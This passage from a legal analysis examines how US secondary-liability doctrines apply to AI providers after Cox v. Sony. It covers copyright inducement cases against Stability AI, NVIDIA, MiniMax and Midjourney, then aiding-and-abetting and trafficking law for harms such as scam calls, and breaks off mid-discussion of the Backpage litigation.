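The *Times* also can no longer reply that OpenAI knowingly helped its users if OpenAI persuades the court that they are responsible for what ChatGPT writes. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the remaining claims reached the summary judgment stage in September and may go to trial.

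Some judges have been slower to adjust. A week after *Cox*, *Judge Chhabria denies Meta's motion to dismiss Entrepreneur Media's contributory infringement claim* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reported that a federal judge in California had let a contributory infringement claim against Meta proceed. His opinion focused on what Meta knew and did not mention *Cox*.

### Can ignored complaints still prove intent?

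The most direct attempt to limit *Cox* came six days after the decision, when Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong of the federal court in Los Angeles let a contributory infringement claim against Twitter continue, although Twitter had asked for judgment before trial. The photographer Michael Grecco alleged that he had emailed Twitter takedown requests for 111 photographs posted by its users, and that Twitter did nothing. The judge reasoned that Twitter knew about the photographs and that removing them would have been a simple measure. In a footnote, she distinguished *Cox* on the grounds that Grecco had given notice of specific material, Twitter had taken no action, and Grecco alleged that Twitter's infringement was wilful.

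The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (2026) reads the ruling as a warning to companies that ignore specific complaints. Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, whereas Twitter, according to Grecco, had done nothing. If that reading is right, an API provider that ignores a studio's emails risks liability, while one that sends its customers warnings is fairly safe.

The contributory part of the ruling seems unlikely to survive. *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the record companies had also sent Cox many notices. Frimpong held that failing to remove the photographs did not show a purpose of promoting infringement, which rules out inducement. That leaves tailoring, which fails because Twitter clearly has substantial lawful uses. Thomas did cite Cox's warnings to subscribers as evidence that it had not encouraged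 infringement, but a company does not encourage infringement merely by sending no warnings.

A better defense of the ruling would distinguish hosting from access. Twitter stored the photographs on its own servers and could delete them, whereas Cox could only cut off a household's internet. But Frimpong did not rely on this difference, and Thomas stated his test for service providers in general. To confine *Cox* to internet access, lower courts would have to treat most of its reasoning as irrelevant.

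Later decisions have gone the other way. In July 2026 another judge of the same court dismissed Lee's contributory claim against eBay over karaoke machines that he said contained his songs. In August the same judge dismissed Lee's claim against YouTube, although Lee alleged that it had knowingly left some infringing videos up. *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*, on Eric Goldman's blog, covers both rulings. The rulings are an imperfect test because Lee had no lawyer and eBay had apparently removed the listings he reported. Twitter's owner has also filed a renewed motion to dismiss a suit by music publishers in Tennessee, which began as a material-contribution case (X Corp., 2026).

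Lee's complaint against eBay is closer to the AI cases than Grecco's is. He wanted eBay to prevent new listings after it had removed the old ones. A studio that complains to an API provider wants something similar, because the provider can only refuse to make more pictures. It does not display the customer's existing ones, so it has nothing to take down. Even if the Ninth Circuit upheld *Grecco*, a provider could argue that failing to remove a known file is different from failing to prevent a future one.

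Frimpong also let Grecco pursue a claim for direct infringement, reasoning that Twitter's refusal to act was its own conduct and not its users'. This theory would avoid *Cox*, because direct infringement requires no intent. But it stretches the volitional-conduct rule a long way, and in June 2026 a judge in northern California rejected a similar argument against YouTube. A studio suing an image generator has a better argument for direct liability, because the generator made the picture.

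### The image case under the old rule and the new

Suppose the customer in the image case makes 300 pictures of the studio's character in March. On 1 April the studio sends the provider a complaint that identifies the account and includes examples. An employee checks the logs, finds prompts that name the character and does nothing. The customer makes another 200 pictures in April. The table shows the likely result for contributory infringement, assuming that the customer is the direct infringer.

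| Rule | 300 pictures before the complaint | 200 pictures after the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Second Circuit before *Cox* | Liable if the provider had reason to know | Liable |
| Ninth Circuit before *Cox* | Not liable without actual knowledge of specific infringement | Liable if a simple measure would have stopped them |
| *Cox* majority | Not liable | Not liable |
| *Cox* concurrence | Not liable | Possibly liable |

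Before Cox v. Sony, the studio's complaint was decisive, because a provider that kept making pictures after receiving it knew what the customer was doing and could have used its filter or closed the account. Now the complaint makes no difference to contributory infringement unless the studio can also find evidence that the provider encouraged the copying or sold a service with no substantial lawful use. A general image generator has substantial lawful uses, such as drawing landscapes and company logos, and this provider is assumed not to have advertised its skill with famous characters.

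The studio might do better under trademark law if the character is also a registered brand and the customer prints it on T-shirts. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that a supplier is responsible if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Ochoa notes that the Court rejected almost the same rule for copyright in *Cox* without mentioning the trademark case. He expects defendants to challenge the trademark rule.

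*Cox* changes little for the open-weight provider in the fine-tune case, which could already rely on *Sony*. It mostly helps the API provider, which now has nearly the same protection against contributory claims while keeping its logs and its control. This weakens one incentive to publish a model's weights. An API provider can also now read complaints without creating contributory liability. It would still be unwise to ignore them, because in a vicarious claim the studio could use the same email to show that the provider knew which pictures to look for and could have stopped the next 200.

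## Inducement and services tailored to wrongdoing

After *Cox*, to hold a provider contributorily liable, a copyright owner must prove that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service with no substantial lawful use. Neither test depends on whether the provider keeps logs, can close accounts or charges per image, so an open-weight provider has no built-in advantage. The defendants who lost the leading inducement case had about as little control over their users as a developer that publishes its weights.

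### What Grokster and StreamCast did

Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. The searches and the files never passed through the companies' machines, so neither company could see who was copying what. People had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software. A statistician working for the film studios and record companies found that nearly 90% of the files on one of the networks were copyrighted. The Ninth Circuit still held that neither company was liable, because the software had lawful uses and the companies did not know about specific infringements while they could still act.

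The Supreme Court unanimously revived the case in 2005. Justice David Souter's opinion makes a company liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a device with the object of promoting that infringement. The claimant must prove that object by showing "clear expression or other affirmative steps taken to foster infringement".

The two companies left plenty of proof. When it seemed that the courts would shut Napster down, both tried to attract its users. StreamCast released a program compatible with Napster, sent advertisements to people who used such programs, and drafted one that read, "When the lights went off at Napster . . . where did the users go?" Grokster put codes in its website so that people who searched for "Napster" would find it, and sent users a newsletter promoting popular copyrighted material. Both companies also answered emails from people asking for help playing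 copyrighted films they had downloaded.

Souter also noted that neither company tried to filter out copyrighted files, and that StreamCast had turned down an offer of help with monitoring and blocked the internet addresses of firms it suspected of monitoring. He added that both companies made their money from advertising shown while people used the software, so their income rose with use, most of which was infringing.

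Neither of those facts would have been enough without the pursuit of Napster's users. Souter warned in a footnote that a court could not hold a company liable merely for failing to prevent infringement if its product had substantial lawful uses. He also wrote that the advertising income would not be enough on its own. Ordinary activities such as technical support and product updates are not enough either.

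Souter treated StreamCast's draft advertisement as evidence even though the company may never have published it, because a message matters mainly as proof of what the company intended. A studio suing an AI provider therefore shouldn't need to show that the customer who copied its character had seen any particular advertisement, although it must show that someone infringed.

Souter also treated distributing the tool, not just encouraging its misuse, as part of the wrong. This should worry an open-weight provider that launches a model with pictures of film characters and deletes the pictures a month later, because deleting them doesn't remove the model from the computers of people who downloaded it.

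### An article good for nothing else

The other route to proving intent comes from patent law. Suppose a supplier sells a part that fits only one patented machine. Buyers have no other use for the part, so American judges from the 1870s onwards presumed that the supplier intended the infringement, even though the supplier had not built the machine. A federal appeals court in 1903 called such an article "good for nothing else". If the part also fits other machines, patent lawyers call it a staple article of commerce, and the seller gets the protection that the Court extended to Sony's video recorder.

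The patent statute now covers inducement in section 271(b) and specially made parts in section 271(c). *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026), a post on the patent law blog Patently-O, notes that the Supreme Court has spent decades trying to keep copyright law parallel to these rules.

It is unclear exactly how much lawful use is "substantial". The studios in *Grokster* asked the Court to hold that a product fails the test if people use it "principally" to infringe, but the Court declined to decide. Justice Stephen Breyer read *Sony* as protecting a product unless people would use it almost exclusively to infringe. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg found no such rule in *Sony*, and she did not think the two companies' evidence of lawful use was enough to excuse them. Thomas relied on Ginsburg's opinion for the tailoring rule in *Cox*, so a claimant can argue that he meant the rule as she did. But the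 rule concerns what a service is "capable of", which favours the defendant.

Thomas also wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion that Cox "did not tailor its service to make copyright infringement easier". This sounds looser than the strict definition he had just applied, since many products with lawful uses make infringement easier. Copyright owners will no doubt quote the sentence, but Thomas gave no sign of replacing the strict definition.

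### From Stable Diffusion to NVIDIA's scripts

*Andersen v. Stability AI* tested inducement against a developer that had released its model's weights. Artists sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and in August 2024 Judge William Orrick in California let them add a claim of induced infringement, as The Verge Today's *Stability midjourney artist lawsuit copyright trademark claims approved* reports. The artists relied on a boast by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate them. Orrick thought it plausible that Stability had designed the model to facilitate infringement.

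That reasoning looks weaker after *Cox*. A boast about what a model can do falls short of an invitation to copy. Under *Sony*, a court also cannot infer intent solely from the design of a product that has substantial lawful uses, which an image generator plainly has. The boast may help the artists more as evidence that the weights are themselves a copy, but that is a claim of direct infringement.

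A more durable idea comes from *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, which concerns NVIDIA's NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit that companies use to build language models. The toolkit included scripts that automatically download a text collection called The Pile and prepare it for training. The plaintiffs, a group of authors, allege that The Pile contained about 196,640 books from pirate sources. In its brief on *Cox*, NVIDIA (2026) replied that the plaintiffs had not accused it of marketing the framework as a way to get copyrighted books. It also argued that the download was an optional setting that customers would have to modify a script to use.

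In May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar refused to dismiss the contributory claim. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), he judged the scripts and not the whole toolkit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's ISP piracy defense backfires as judge refuses to dismiss copyright lawsuit* quotes the plaintiffs' allegation that the scripts "have no other purpose" than to speed up infringement. Tigar also accepted the inducement theory. He held that advertising is only one example of an inducing act, and that a company can encourage infringement by writing and handing out code that downloads and unpacks the copyrighted files.

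The inducement ruling depends on the tailoring ruling more than it seems to. *Sony* forbids courts to find intent from code alone if the code has substantial lawful uses. Tigar's view of inducement is therefore consistent with *Sony* only if he was right to treat the scripts as the product.

Even the scripts may have lawful uses. The Pile contains more than the disputed books, and NVIDIA says it trained one of its own models on other parts of it. Some customers might also have a fair use defence for training, in which case NVIDIA would not have induced infringement by them. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz point out that the judge accepted the authors' allegations only provisionally, and that they still have to prove what the scripts were for.

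Tigar dismissed the vicarious claim but gave the authors a chance to rewrite it. They had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop customers from using pirated books. An open-weight provider similarly lacks control over what its users do, and the case shows that this does not protect a company that ships a suspicious extra tool with its product. Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports that Tigar has since let the authors add claims that NVIDIA itself distributed books, partly through file-sharing.

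By contrast, the inducement claim in *Eight Mile Style v. Meta* failed. The publishers of 243 songs, many of them recorded by Eminem, sued over the music libraries and video tools on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and pleaded inducement as a separate claim. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports that the court dismissed that claim because, after *Cox*, inducement is only a way of proving the intent that contributory infringement requires. A claimant who proves encouragement therefore still needs a direct infringer, and the publishers had not plausibly identified any user who infringed their songs with Meta's tools.

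The court added that Meta had not encouraged infringement by promoting features with substantial lawful uses, such as music stickers and a tool for remixing other people's videos. The decision is easier to reconcile with *Nazemian* than their opposite results suggest. Both judges looked at particular features, but music stickers have lawful uses, while NVIDIA's scripts, according to the plaintiffs, have none.

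### The film studios against MiniMax and Midjourney

The studios have better evidence of encouragement than the authors or the music publishers had. MiniMax, a Chinese company, runs an image and video generator called Hailuo AI and markets it as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery allege that it advertised the service with AI-generated pictures of their characters on Instagram, TikTok and WeChat, and paid Instagram users to do the same. They also allege that it sponsored tutorials, including one on making a video of "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park" (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *AI Back in Court*).

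Nanonoble, MiniMax's affiliate in Singapore, asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney’s copyright claims* (2026) reports that Nanonoble relied on *Cox* and also argued that American copyright law does not reach training done abroad. On the secondary liability claim, it argued that it had neither tailored the service to infringement nor encouraged anyone to infringe.

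Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. rejected the motion on 22 May. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), he found that the advertising with the studios' characters was enough, at this stage, to plead inducement. He also found that MiniMax's application for an American trademark was enough, for now, to let an American court hear the case against it. The ruling suggests that *Cox* gives little protection early in a case to a generative AI company whose own advertisements show the kind of output the claimant objects to.

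Midjourney's case is closer. In their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), Disney and Universal called its image generator a "virtual vending machine" for copies of their characters. They alleged that Midjourney used those characters to promote the service, that it had technology to block violence and nudity but would not use similar measures for their characters, and that it kept releasing new versions after they complained. Warner Bros. sued later in 2025, and the court joined the two cases.

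Midjourney asked in July 2026 for judgment on the contributory claims without a trial. It argued that a service is not liable merely because some users exploit it to infringe, and that the studios had not alleged the affirmative encouragement that inducement requires, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). It also denied displaying protected material or encouraging users to produce it, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

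The studios answered in August that Midjourney had ignored their theory of vicarious liability and that their complaints were "replete with allegations" of its intent (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026). They also accused Midjourney of misreading *Cox*, which they said does not affect claims of intentional promotion (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). Midjourney replied two weeks later that the studios were relying on conclusory allegations and on the conduct of third parties, for which it was not responsible (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026).

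Judge John Kronstadt does not appear to have ruled yet. The studios probably have enough to survive, because Kronstadt must take their factual allegations as true, and using the characters to sell subscriptions is close to what Blumenfeld accepted against MiniMax in the same court. But the allegation is less detailed than the one against MiniMax, at least in the complaint's opening summary. The allegations about the vending machine and the missing filter add little on their own, since under *Grokster* the lack of a filter can only strengthen other evidence of intent.

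If Midjourney wins, it will still face the direct claims and, unless the judge rules otherwise, the vicarious one. Meanwhile, the lawyers are gathering evidence. In September a magistrate judge approved an agreed procedure that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

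### Which part of the product is the "service"?

A general image generator has substantial lawful uses. But AI companies sell it with menus, styles, templates and specialised versions, and the result can depend entirely on which part a court examines.

Suppose an image service makes 100 million pictures in a month, and 2 million of them infringe by copying someone's character. The service offers a preset that inserts one studio's character into users' holiday photographs. Users make 500,000 of the month's pictures with it, and 480,000 of those infringe. Overall, 98% of the service's pictures are lawful, but only 4% of those made with the preset are.

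NVIDIA argued in effect that a court should look at the whole product, as the Supreme Court did with internet access in *Cox*. But the patent rule applied to parts from the beginning, and if courts looked only at the whole, a company could protect any piracy tool by bundling it with a word processor. If courts look at parts, however, a clever claimant can divide any product until one piece has no lawful use. Someone who recorded a film on a Betamax over its owner's objection, intending to sell the tape, used the machine unlawfully, but that use was not a separate product that Sony sold.

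A sensible limit is to judge only the parts of a service that the provider built or selected and offered for a distinct purpose. Under this limit, a customer's prompt is not part of the service, however unlawful the request. No court has adopted this limit, but it is consistent with *Nazemian*, *Eight Mile* and *Cox*. The table shows how it would apply to an image provider.

| Part | Example | Likely result |
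|---|---|---|
| The whole model | Draws anything from a description | Substantial lawful use |
| A general feature | Redraws the user's photograph as a cartoon | Substantial lawful use, as with Meta's tools |
| A fine-tuned version made by the provider | Specialises in watercolours | Substantial lawful use |
| A fine-tuned version made by the provider | Trained only on stills of one studio's character | Probably tailored |
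| A preset written by the provider | Adds that character to a holiday photograph | Probably tailored |
| A customer's own prompt | Names the character | Not a part of the provider's service |

The table uses "probably" because the character preset may have lawful uses. The studio's licensed toymaker could use it lawfully, and so could a parodist in some cases, so a provider would argue that these uses are substantial. The character's copyright may also have expired. The American copyright in the earliest Mickey Mouse cartoons, for example, expired in 2024, so a preset that copied only that version of him would be lawful.

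Fine-tuning sold as a service is harder to classify. If a customer uploads thirty stills of a copyrighted character and the API provider trains and hosts the resulting model, that model may have almost no lawful use, but the customer did the tailoring. Section 271(c) of the patent statute requires the seller to know that the article was "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement. A court that applied this requirement here would probably excuse a provider that had never looked at the stills. A provider that had looked at them and kept hosting the model would face a greater risk of liability, though it could cite *Cox* for the rule that knowledge is not intent.

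### Grading the evidence of intent

Most providers will not offer anything tailored to infringement, so claimants will usually need evidence that the provider encouraged it. According to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), a general-purpose AI platform will likely be safe if it does not "market, design, or otherwise steer" its tool toward infringement. Some kinds of evidence of steering are much stronger than others.

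| Evidence | Weight | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements or sponsored tutorials that use the studio's character | Strong | A licence from the studio |
| Internal messages about attracting people who want to copy | Strong, even if nobody outside saw them | Weak if they only acknowledge that some users copy |
| Suggested prompts that name the character | Strong if staff wrote them | Weaker if software generated them from popular searches |
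| Showcase pictures of the character | Fairly strong if staff chose them | Weak if users posted them without any selection |
| Removal of a working copyright filter | Moderate | Strong if staff wanted to win back infringing customers; weak if the filter blocked too many lawful requests |
| No copyright filter at any time | Weak | Adds weight to other evidence |
| Income that grows with use | Weak | Adds weight to other evidence |
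| Ignored complaints | Weak after *Cox* | Adds weight if staff told customers not to worry about them |
| Technical support and updates | None | Becomes evidence if staff help with a plainly infringing task |

The showcase pictures matter in Midjourney's case because its reply blames third parties. A gallery that automatically displays whatever users have made is closer to an unmoderated noticeboard than to an advertisement. But if an employee picks the best fifty pictures for the home page and twelve of them are of Darth Vader, the company will have trouble arguing that its customers made that choice.

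Removing a safeguard is ambiguous evidence of intent without an explanation of why it was removed. Describing an open-weight model as "uncensored" is also ambiguous, because users may take it to mean that the model will write about sex, politics or violence. Sony's advertisements urged people to "build a library" of recorded programmes, but the Court did not treat them as encouragement to infringe because people could build a library lawfully. "Uncensored" is probably similar for copyright, unlike a model page's claim that the model "knows every Disney princess".

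Claimants can collect advertisements, prompts and gallery pictures before they sue, but they usually see internal messages only if the claim survives the defendant's first motions. A company with discreet marketing and incriminating emails may therefore get the claim dismissed before the claimant sees the emails. StreamCast's internal documents also came out in litigation, but it had advertised openly as well.

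A critic could object that the test mainly punishes careless marketing. A provider that never mentions famous characters gets the same customers, because users tell one another on Reddit what the model can draw, and the studio loses just as much. The objection is fair for API providers, although a studio can still sue them for vicarious or direct infringement. Those claims are often unavailable too when an open-weight provider keeps quiet.

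The Supreme Court reasoned in *Grokster* that a rule based on purpose leaves honest inventors alone. Companies can also comply with it easily, since checking an advertisement is much simpler than removing a character such as Darth Vader from a trained model. These points support the rule as a protection for new technology, but they do little to justify it to a studio that lost sales to infringement.

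### The fine-tune case, run twice

Suppose the stranger in the fine-tune case trains the free weights to draw one studio's character and posts the altered version for download.

Both routes fail in a suit against the developer of the general model. The model draws landscapes, logos and much else, so it is not tailored to infringement, and the developer promoted none of the copying. A licence that forbids infringement would help the developer a little, because *Cox* treated attempts to discourage infringement as evidence against inducement. The studio might point out that the developer knew people would alter its model in this way and released it without protections against tampering, but neither knowledge nor a failure to prevent infringement proves intent.

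Small changes to the facts could alter this result. If the developer's model page included a recipe for training the model on film characters, with a still from a famous cartoon as the worked example, the page would be instructing users how to infringe, which *Grokster* listed as evidence of inducement. If the developer bundled a script that downloaded the studio's films as training material, the studio could follow *Nazemian* and base a claim on the script alone.

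The studio has a claim against the stranger on both routes. The stranger directly infringes with any pictures they make, and may be contributorily liable for pictures made by people who download the altered version. The download page will usually provide the evidence of encouragement, because people who share a model that draws one character tend to name the character and post samples.

The stranger's best defence on tailoring is that the altered version keeps all the original's abilities and can still draw landscapes. A court should probably give this little weight, since anyone who wants landscapes already has the original for free. The defence is weaker still if the stranger shares only a small add-on file, as people who fine-tune image models often do. The file does nothing without the original model and adds only the character, so it closely resembles the part that fits one patented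 machine.

The law therefore puts the blame on the person who adapted the model for copying, which seems right. But that person may be known only by a pseudonym on a download site and have no money to pay the studio damages.

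## Harms outside copyright

If the stranger in the fine-tune case had trained the model to make sexual images of children instead of a film character, the harm would be much worse, but the copyright doctrines would not help the victims. Those doctrines also don't cover scam calls, shootings or hacking, which are among the most feared misuses of AI. To hold an AI provider liable for a user's wrong of this kind, a plaintiff needs a rule from the general law, usually employer's liability or aiding and abetting, or a statute about that particular harm.

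### Supervision and profit are not enough

The copyright test for vicarious liability would strongly favor a fraud victim, because the API provider in the fraud case can refuse the caller's requests and earns a fee on each one it accepts. But judges developed that test for copyright and have declined to use it as a general rule.

In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), a couple accused an estate agent of stopping them from buying a house because they were of different races. They sued the agent's firm and its president and only shareholder, David Meyer. Meyer had authority over the agent and stood to profit from the firm's sales, which is roughly what the copyright test requires. The Ninth Circuit held that this authority made Meyer liable. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because under the ordinary rule an employer is liable for its agent's wrongs, and the employer here was the firm, not Meyer.

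Trademark law, the field closest to copyright, doesn't use the test either. In *Hard Rock Cafe v. Concession Services* (1992), a vendor had sold counterfeit Hard Rock T-shirts at a flea market, and the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, refused to apply the copyright test to the market's operator. The operator could be vicariously liable for trademark infringement only if it and the vendor were something like partners or jointly controlled the T-shirts. Four years later, the Ninth Circuit let a vicarious copyright claim go ahead against the Fresno flea market on very similar facts.

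For most wrongs outside copyright, American law holds a company liable for someone else's conduct only if the company was itself at fault or had a much closer relationship with the wrongdoer than seller and customer. Extending the copyright test to these wrongs has some appeal, since a company that could have stopped a wrong and made money from it seems a fair one to bear the loss. But the test would cover too many businesses. A phone company can disconnect a scammer and may charge for every call, and a bank can freeze the account that receives the money.

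### Why a customer is not an employee

Employer's liability (respondeat superior) is strict. If a delivery driver runs a red light and injures a cyclist, the delivery company pays, even if it trained the driver well and forbade speeding. It doesn't matter whether the company made any money from that trip.

The rule applies only when the wrongdoer is an employee, or another agent who has agreed to act on the principal's behalf and under its control, and commits the wrong while doing the job. If a driver takes the company van at the weekend to rob a shop, the company is usually not liable, because the driver was not working for it at the time. A company is also generally not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor who decides how to do the work, though there are exceptions.

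A paying customer is not the provider's agent, because the customer has not agreed to act for the provider. A customer who uses a model to make scam calls, for example, does so for their own benefit. The provider's terms may forbid fraud, but forbidding certain uses does not direct the customer's work, just as a landlord who bans smoking does not make the tenants employees. If either works for the other, the provider works for the customer, who gives the instructions and pays for the result.

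An AI company's agents might include people who promote or sell its product, such as the Instagram users whom MiniMax allegedly paid to advertise its video generator, or a reseller who sells access in the provider's name. That would make the company liable for what they did as promoters or sellers, but not for what their audience later did with the model.

Companies have also tried to treat the software as a separate person. Air Canada made that argument after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected it in 2024 and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. According to *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide to criminal liability for generative AI, the tribunal treated the chatbot's statements as the airline's own rather than relying on employer's liability. That should worry the deployer in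 the hosted-app case more than the model's supplier.

### The burglar's bookkeeper

Bernard Welch burgled houses around Washington for five years, and in 1980 he killed Michael Halberstam, a doctor who came home during a burglary. Linda Hamilton, who lived with Welch, kept the accounts and typed letters to the people who bought his stolen goods, but she didn't go on any of the burglaries or know about the killing beforehand. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a federal appeals court in Washington held her liable for the killing. The judges thought that she must have known the money came from some kind of theft, and that violence was a foreseeable result of burgling people's homes.

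This is the leading American case on civil aiding and abetting. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) summarises its three elements:

1. The person whom the defendant helped must have committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
2. The defendant must have been "generally aware" of having a role in an illegal activity when giving the help.
3. The defendant must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

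*Halberstam* also lists six factors for deciding whether help was substantial. The table applies them to Hamilton and to the API provider in the fraud case, assuming nobody has yet complained about the caller.

| Factor | Hamilton | API provider |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the wrong | Burglary pays only if someone can sell the goods | The fraud consists of a script and a voice, and the models supply both |
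| Amount of help | Years of letters and accounts | Much of what the victim hears |
| Presence at the scene | Absent | Absent, unless the model voices the call live |
| Relationship with the wrongdoer | Lived together | One customer among many |
| State of mind | Knew that the business was criminal | Knows only that some customers are criminals |
| Duration | Five years | As long as the account stays open |

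The provider looks worse than Hamilton on the first two factors, but its position is much stronger on relationship and state of mind, which later cases suggest matter more.

### Twitter and the nightclub attack

In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul for ISIS. The family of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law that makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, had recommended its posts to likely readers, and had earned money from advertisements beside them.

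The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The family had satisfied the first two *Halberstam* elements, since ISIS had committed a wrong and the companies knew they were playing some role in its activities. But the companies had not consciously taken part in the attack. They dealt with ISIS at arm's length, as they did with everybody else, and the Court saw running such a platform as no more blameworthy than creating email or mobile phones. The family was essentially complaining that the companies had done too little to remove ISIS. The Court called this "passive nonfeasance", a failure to act, and said such a claim needs especially strong evidence of help and knowledge. It also knew of no duty requiring communication companies to cut off customers they discover using the service illegally.

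Google allegedly went further than the others by reviewing ISIS videos and sharing advertising revenue with the people who posted them. The Court found that this was not enough, because the family had not said how much money changed hands or what the videos showed. It left open that a larger or better documented payment might be enough.

An API provider will rely on *Twitter*, but its position is weaker than Twitter's in some respects. The Court stressed that ISIS had not used the platforms to plan the Reina attack. People do use chatbots for planning, and a scam script is part of the fraud itself. Twitter's algorithms also matched any post with any interested reader, whereas a model writes new text to fit a particular person's request. The provider can reply that, like those algorithms, it treats criminals the same as other users.

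The Court balances help against knowledge, so very substantial help can make up for weaker evidence of knowledge, and vice versa. Because a model can give a criminal much more help than a social network can, a provider can be held liable on weaker evidence of knowledge than would have been needed against Twitter.

### Gun makers and a mail-order pharmacy

Two years later the Court considered companies that knew some of their products would reach criminals. Mexico had sued seven American gun makers for supplying dealers who sold illegally to traffickers for the drug cartels. A federal statute shields gun makers from most suits over criminals' use of their guns, so Mexico had to show that the companies had themselves broken gun laws. It alleged that they had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales.

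In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that gun manufacturers aided and abetted dealers' illegal sales to Mexican traffickers. Aiding and abetting requires an affirmative act and an intention to help the crime succeed. An ordinary merchant does not meet that standard merely by knowing that some buyers will misuse the goods. Mexico had not identified the dealers who broke the law, and the manufacturers sold to wholesalers rather than directly to dealers. The manufacturers were at most indifferent to the illegal sales.

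Much of what Mexico alleged has an equivalent in AI. Mexico complained that the gun makers did not monitor their dealers or restrict bulk sales, failures that Kagan treated as nonfeasance. A critic might similarly complain that an API provider lets deployers send requests without identifying their users. Mexico also complained that criminals could scrape off the serial numbers. An open-weight developer whose safeguards users can remove faces a similar complaint, and has a good defense in *Smith & Wesson*. The case also offers a good defense for features that criminals like, if law-abiding customers like them too.

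Kagan contrasted the gun makers with the mail-order pharmacy in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943). The pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, when a typical doctor bought 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By weight, that is at least 300 times as much. The pharmacy gave the doctor special discounts, used high-pressure sales methods, and continued after law enforcement had warned it. It was guilty because it had done far more than fill orders.

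An AI company could be in the pharmacy's position if it kept pushing volume discounts on a customer who claimed to run a dental practice but generated 60,000 calls a month impersonating banks' security teams. Suspicious quantities alone would be weaker evidence, partly because lawful customers' use of a model varies far more than doctors' drug orders do. One honest business may send a thousand times as many requests as another.

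*Twitter* and *Smith & Wesson* interpret federal statutes, but someone who lost money to a scam call would usually sue under state law, and state judges are free to develop their own rules. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, an appeals court held in *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005) that even a bank's ordinary transactions for a customer can count as substantial assistance. The bank must actually know that those transactions are helping the customer commit a particular wrong, not just that the customer is doing something improper. A judge who followed *Casey* would not need to find that an API provider had given a scam caller special treatment, so the dispute would be about what the provider knew.

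### Trademark and the customer you know about

Trademark law can hold suppliers liable for infringement by the people they supply. Ives Laboratories sold a drug in distinctively coloured capsules, and competitors sold generic versions in the same colours. Some pharmacists put the generics in bottles labelled with Ives's brand name. In *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982), the Supreme Court said that a manufacturer is liable if it intentionally induces infringement, or if it continues to supply someone "whom it knows or has reason to know" is infringing. Courts later extended the rule to service providers that directly control and monitor the means of infringement.

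In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the Second Circuit considered how much a company must know about its users' trademark infringement to be liable for it. Tiffany had bought Tiffany-branded silver jewellery on eBay and judged about three quarters of it to be counterfeit. It argued that eBay therefore had reason to know about the problem and should have dealt with it. The court held that general knowledge wasn't enough, and that eBay had to know which particular listings were infringing. Because eBay had taken down the listings that Tiffany reported, it was not liable for the infringement. The court added that a company may not deliberately avoid learning about particular infringing sales.

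The *Inwood* rule could matter in the fraud case because the bank the caller is impersonating may have a trademark claim against the caller for using its name. If the bank reports the account and the API provider keeps serving it, the bank can rely on *Inwood*. The customer who lost their life savings has to rely on aiding and abetting, and may lose. This result is hard to defend, since the customer suffered much more. *Inwood* may not survive *Cox*, however.

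### The company that helped Backpage grow

US federal trafficking law lets victims of forced labour and sex trafficking sue the trafficker, and also anyone who "knowingly benefits" from taking part in a venture that the person "knew or should have known" was involved in trafficking. Unlike aiding and abetting, liability for benefiting does not require an intention to help the crime succeed, and carelessness about the nature of the venture can be enough.

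Backpage was a classified advertising website that the U.S. Department of Justice called the internet's leading forum for prostitution advertisements. A trafficker used it to sell a 13-year-old runaway, known in court as G.G. She and her mother sued Salesforce, which sold customer-management software to Backpage. Salesforce posted no advertisements and did not know about G.G.

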